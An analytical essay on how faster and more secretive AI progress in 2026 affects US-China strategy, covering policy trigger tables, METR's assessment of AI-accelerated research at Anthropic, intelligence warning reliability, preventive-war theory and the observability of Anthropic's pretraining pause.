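Suppose a nuclear-armed state's best AI models trail its rival's by about six months. The state is building its own chips, buys some AI services from the rival and supplies minerals that the rival's factories need. The two governments have a hotline for incidents. The state might adopt the following triggers for changing course, in which all the numbers are invented.

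| Change | Trigger | Check before acting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten | Its flagship models are more than ten months behind at two releases in a row | Two groups using different tests agree | Move money from copying to network protection and secure nuclear forces, and ask for talks on automated AI research |
| Tighten | The rival's government uses AI to disrupt power supplies or hospitals | Two agencies identify the attacker separately, after asking the rival for an explanation | Remove the rival's AI from sensitive networks and limit mineral exports, but keep the incident line open |
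| Relax | The rival's intrusions into civilian networks fall by half for a year | Defenders have searched just as hard, and an ally sees a similar fall | Begin exchanging methods for testing models |
| Relax | The rival observes a defensive catch-up period for two powerful models in a row | Defenders received warnings in time to fix serious flaws | Make the same promise and widen the talks |

The ten-month threshold is four months above the current lag because estimates of a lag can be wrong by two months or more, as with Kimi K3, and measurement error alone could trigger a much closer threshold. For the same reason, the state should not move the money back as soon as the lag drops to nine months, but might wait until it returns to six.

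A state's triggers for tightening and relaxing its policy can be met at the same time. Its lag behind its rival might pass ten months in the same year that the rival's intrusions fall by half. The state could respond by spending more on protection and exchanging testing methods with the rival, because the lag reflects the rival's capabilities rather than its behavior. If the state combined all the evidence into a single threat score, the two changes might cancel out and it would do neither.

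The state has good reason to tell its rival about the triggers for relaxing, since the rival can't work toward a reward it doesn't know about. It should be more careful about disclosing the trigger for hostile use. It could announce that it would respond to attacks on power supplies and hospitals without saying how much damage it would tolerate, so the rival couldn't plan an attack just below the limit.

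## How do faster and more secret advances alter these choices?

The imagined state could use its triggers only if it had time to respond and could see what its rival was doing. Both conditions became harder to meet in 2026. Models began to improve faster, largely because companies were using AI to build them, and some of the fastest progress came in models that few outsiders could examine.

### What a faster pace does to a delay

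The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but was very uncertain about that estimate. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement.

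When progress speeds up, a country that stays six months behind misses more of it. If the frontier moves twice as fast, the country lacks what used to be 12 months of progress, and at four times the old pace it lacks 24. METR's range of speedups for Anthropic puts the figure between about 8 and 18 months. A government that had decided it could live with a six-month lag would have to reconsider, even if the lag hadn't grown.

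A laboratory that takes six months to reproduce each American release might stay six months behind as progress speeds up, so the gap in capability would grow. If it also used AI to speed up its own research, it might shorten the lag.

AI models can now gain new abilities within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. One test is a poor measure of national power, but governments moved much more slowly in those eight months. Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue and then to set up an incident line.

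The table shows how much progress, in months at the old pace, would happen while a government waited for various responses. The eight-month figure for software repairs is invented.

| Response | Months needed | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at four times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the most important software | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Closing the first gap in America's chip rules | 12 | 24 | 48 |
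| Expanding Chinese production of memory for AI chips | At least 24 | At least 48 | At least 96 |
| Getting from the first US-China talks on AI to a planned incident line | 28 | 56 | 112 |

Nobody knows whether progress will reach four times the old pace or stay there for years. But even at twice the pace, a government has to start its slow responses much earlier. Suppose a response takes 24 months and the danger would arrive in 30 months at the old pace. The response would be ready six months early. If the pace doubles, the danger arrives after 15 months, nine months before the response is ready. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

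AI can also speed up some responses, but rarely every part of them. Suppose that, of the eight months of software repairs, finding flaws and writing fixes takes four, and hospitals and power companies need the other four to test and install the fixes. If AI made the finding and writing four times as fast, the repairs would still take five months. If the time a rival needed to match the model that found the flaws also fell, from eight months to two, the defenders would finish three months after the rival caught up instead of just in time.

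A faster pace favours measures that a government can order immediately, such as the June shutdown of Claude Fable 5, which took hours. It also favours slow measures that the government began before it was sure it needed them.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

A foreign government can see much of the physical side of AI, such as data centres and chip purchases. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage says governments and companies can already make informed estimates of how much compute others have. Anyone can also test a released model or read a published paper.

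Brundage points out that knowing where the chips are leaves a lot unknown. A company can use a data centre in another country, which obscures who controls the compute. The same chips can train a new model, run experiments or serve customers. Better algorithms also let a laboratory get more out of the same chips, without any change that an outsider could photograph.

Most of Anthropic's acceleration was of this hidden kind. METR was confident that it did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a foreign agency that tracked only Anthropic's training compute would have missed it. Testing the public models wouldn't have helped much either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone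 looking only at the released models could argue for a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Including the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

The acceleration also surprised specialists. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

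Spies might learn more than the public, but inside information can mislead. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them up to twelve times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. An intelligence agency that stole only the poll results might tell its government that American AI research was moving twelve times as fast as before.

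Delaney thinks an intelligence explosion that took months or years would give China time to notice. A sudden breakthrough could still surprise it, and officials who doubted that today's AI could lead to superintelligence might discount accurate reports. Even a government that knew exactly what a rival's model could do today would struggle to predict how the model would affect the balance of power.

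A leader that is open about its progress might reassure a rival government, but the same details would help that government catch up. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster.

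### How far to trust a warning

Governments must act on signals that are sometimes wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has made a hidden breakthrough, and that an intelligence signal, such as an unexplained shift of chips to internal research, appears in 80% of cases with a breakthrough and 10% of cases without one.

Out of 1,000 such situations, 50 involve a real breakthrough. The signal appears in 40 of those 50 and in 95 of the other 950. A government that sees the signal should therefore raise its estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from 5% to about 30% (40 out of 135).

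A second, equally reliable signal raises the chance to about 77% if the two are independent. If the second signal does not appear, the chance falls to about 9%. Waiting for more evidence is very valuable here.

It is hard to establish that signals are independent, though. Higher electricity use and larger chip purchases might look like two separate warnings when both come from growth in ordinary business. Similarly, reports from two agencies that rely on the same informant amount to only one signal. If a false first signal raised the chance of a false second one from 10% to 50%, both signals together would imply only a 40% chance of a breakthrough.

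Faster progress makes waiting riskier. If a government waits three months for a second signal to confirm a warning, a rival improving at four times the old pace will make what used to be a year's progress in that time. The government must then choose between acting on a warning that is probably false and waiting, which gives the rival time to build on the breakthrough if it is real.

### Attacks on suspicion

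Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, explain how this kind of uncertainty can cause a preventive war. They note that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in military strength, whereas many earlier theories treated shifts in power as something that happens to states, like economic growth. If a rival can see that decision perfectly, its threat to attack deters the state from arming, and peace holds.

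The threat of attack works less well when a state can arm in secret, because the state may be tempted to finish its programme before anyone notices. Its rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a state gains 40 if its secret programme succeeds and loses 60 if its rival discovers and destroys it. If the rival attacks only when it has proof, the programme is worth trying as long as the chance of discovery is below 40%. Above that, the state does better not to start the programme, and the rival has no reason to attack.

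Suppose discovery is less likely than that. The rival would lose 100 if a secret programme succeeded, and would lose 20 by launching an attack that was certain to stop it. It therefore gains on average by attacking whenever it thinks the chance that such a programme exists is above 20%. If it attacked at that threshold, there would be no secret programme four times out of five.

The less a rival would lose by attacking, the less evidence it needs to justify an attack. In the false-alarm example, a single signal gave a 30% chance of a breakthrough, enough to justify an attack with losses of 20. If nuclear retaliation raised the losses to 90, even two independent signals would not be enough. But if covert sabotage carried losses of only 3, the original 5% chance would justify it without any signal. Secrecy therefore adds most to the temptation to use covert sabotage.

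AI differs from the secret arms programmes in this theory because the investment is mostly public. American and Chinese companies are openly trying to build more powerful AI, but a rival can't see whether they have succeeded or what they will do next. A government could threaten to attack if its rival built a forbidden facility, but it is much harder to deter a discovery that might happen during ordinary research.

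Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* examines states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, whereas most models of the commitment problem assume that states know these shifts in advance. It finds that the commitment problem still causes wars, but fewer than those models predict. A government that is unsure how much stronger its rival will become has a reason to wait and revise its estimate. Debs and Monteiro study a different uncertainty, about what the rival is already doing in secret. In AI a government could face both, and faster progress would weaken the case for waiting.

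### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

Brundage and the political scientist Sarah Kreps disagree about which of the two problems matters more. In her chapter, Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives when states don't know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what would provoke them. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster transition would shorten that period. She also hopes that AGI could help governments avoid misunderstandings by predicting how a rival would react to a blockade, for example.

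Brundage thinks the pace of AI progress is the problem because the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, whereas Cold War governments had years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up ways to talk to each other. Competition also leads companies to cut corners. They used to hold some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 their reports typically described external tests lasting a few days to a few weeks. He worries about accidents and misuse as well as war, including a "flash war" in which automated military systems escalate before humans understand what is happening.

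The disagreement is partly about how dangerous each year of ambiguity is and how much danger haste adds. Suppose each ambiguous year carries a 1% risk of a catastrophic war. A slow transition takes twenty years and adds a 5% risk of a catastrophic accident, while a fast one takes five years and adds a 20% risk. The total risk is nearly the same, about 22% for the slow transition and 24% for the fast one. If haste also made laboratories more secretive and doubled the yearly risk of war, the fast transition's total would rise to about 28%.

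Kreps's qualified case for speed assumes enough transparency for governments to follow each other's progress through published evaluations, the size of training runs and similar indicators. METR's heavily redacted report gives some reason to doubt that speed and transparency will go together. Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that finding.

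The events of 2026 therefore fit Brundage's worry better, but they don't refute Kreps, because rapid, secret progress is not the transition she recommends. Such progress could combine the dangers that both describe.

### A pause that rivals can't see

In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that the delay is "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

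Anthropic's delay of a training run may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an AI Futures Project forecast that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop research, so its staff can keep looking for better methods and use them when training begins.

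Anthropic's other commitment, which could matter more, is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by only 126 days, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates all come from the same group's model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

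If only American companies waited 126 days and Chinese laboratories kept up their pace, the delay could use up between a third and two-thirds of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than America's lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

Chinese officials can learn little from Anthropic's pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the disclosure is some evidence that the delay is real. But the company's data centres can stay busy with experiments and customers, so they may look much the same from outside with or without a pretraining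 run.

The pause also was not obviously costly to Anthropic. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't measure what investors thought of the delay, but it gave a suspicious rival no reason to think Anthropic had made a sacrifice.

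OpenAI also stopped training for two weeks after a hack involving the AI company Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reported in August. A foreign agency that detected such a stop might not know whether the reason was safety, a technical fault or preparation for a larger run. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding as it goes along.

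Politics also affects how a rival interprets a pause. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development". Trump rejected the slowdown. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a six-week delay at one company is very weak evidence of what the United States will do.

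### Which postures still work?

Faster and more secret advances make a preventive attack more tempting but less sensible. Speed gives leaders less time to check a warning, while secrecy makes the warning less reliable and the right target harder to find. Leaders who expect this pressure could decide in advance to require independent confirmation before any attack, even if the delay seemed risky at the time.

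Containment depends less on knowing what a rival has discovered. Washington can restrict chips without learning anything about Chinese algorithms, and AI systems that do research need chips to run. But controls work slowly, so new ones are a poor response to a breakthrough that has already happened.

Engagement works best when the two sides have agreed on the rules beforehand. A staffed incident line could help within hours, while a treaty that governments began to negotiate after a breakthrough might come too late. METR published its main conclusions without revealing Anthropic's methods. Evaluators in both countries might similarly report whether research had passed an agreed speed and keep the causes confidential. Beijing would be unlikely to accept the word of an American nonprofit alone, so the governments would have to choose evaluators that both trusted.

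Speed and secrecy weaken fast following more than any other hedge, because both make it harder for a state to keep up with its rival. Hedges such as secure nuclear forces and isolated backup systems don't require a state to keep up or to know exactly what its rival has built, but they must be in place before the breakthrough.

A state can also combine limited pressure with cooperation. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising state is hostile. If the declining state rewards every friendly gesture by leaving its rival alone, a hostile rival gains a lot by pretending to be friendly. Limited containment reduces that gain, so friendly gestures become better evidence of good intentions. In the model, this evidence can be strong enough to avert a preventive war even when the shift in power is large.

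A rival's gestures can reassure the declining state only if that state can observe them. It would learn almost nothing from a promise to pause a secret training run. Declaring data centres or admitting evaluators would be more useful, because the declining state could check whether its rival had followed through.
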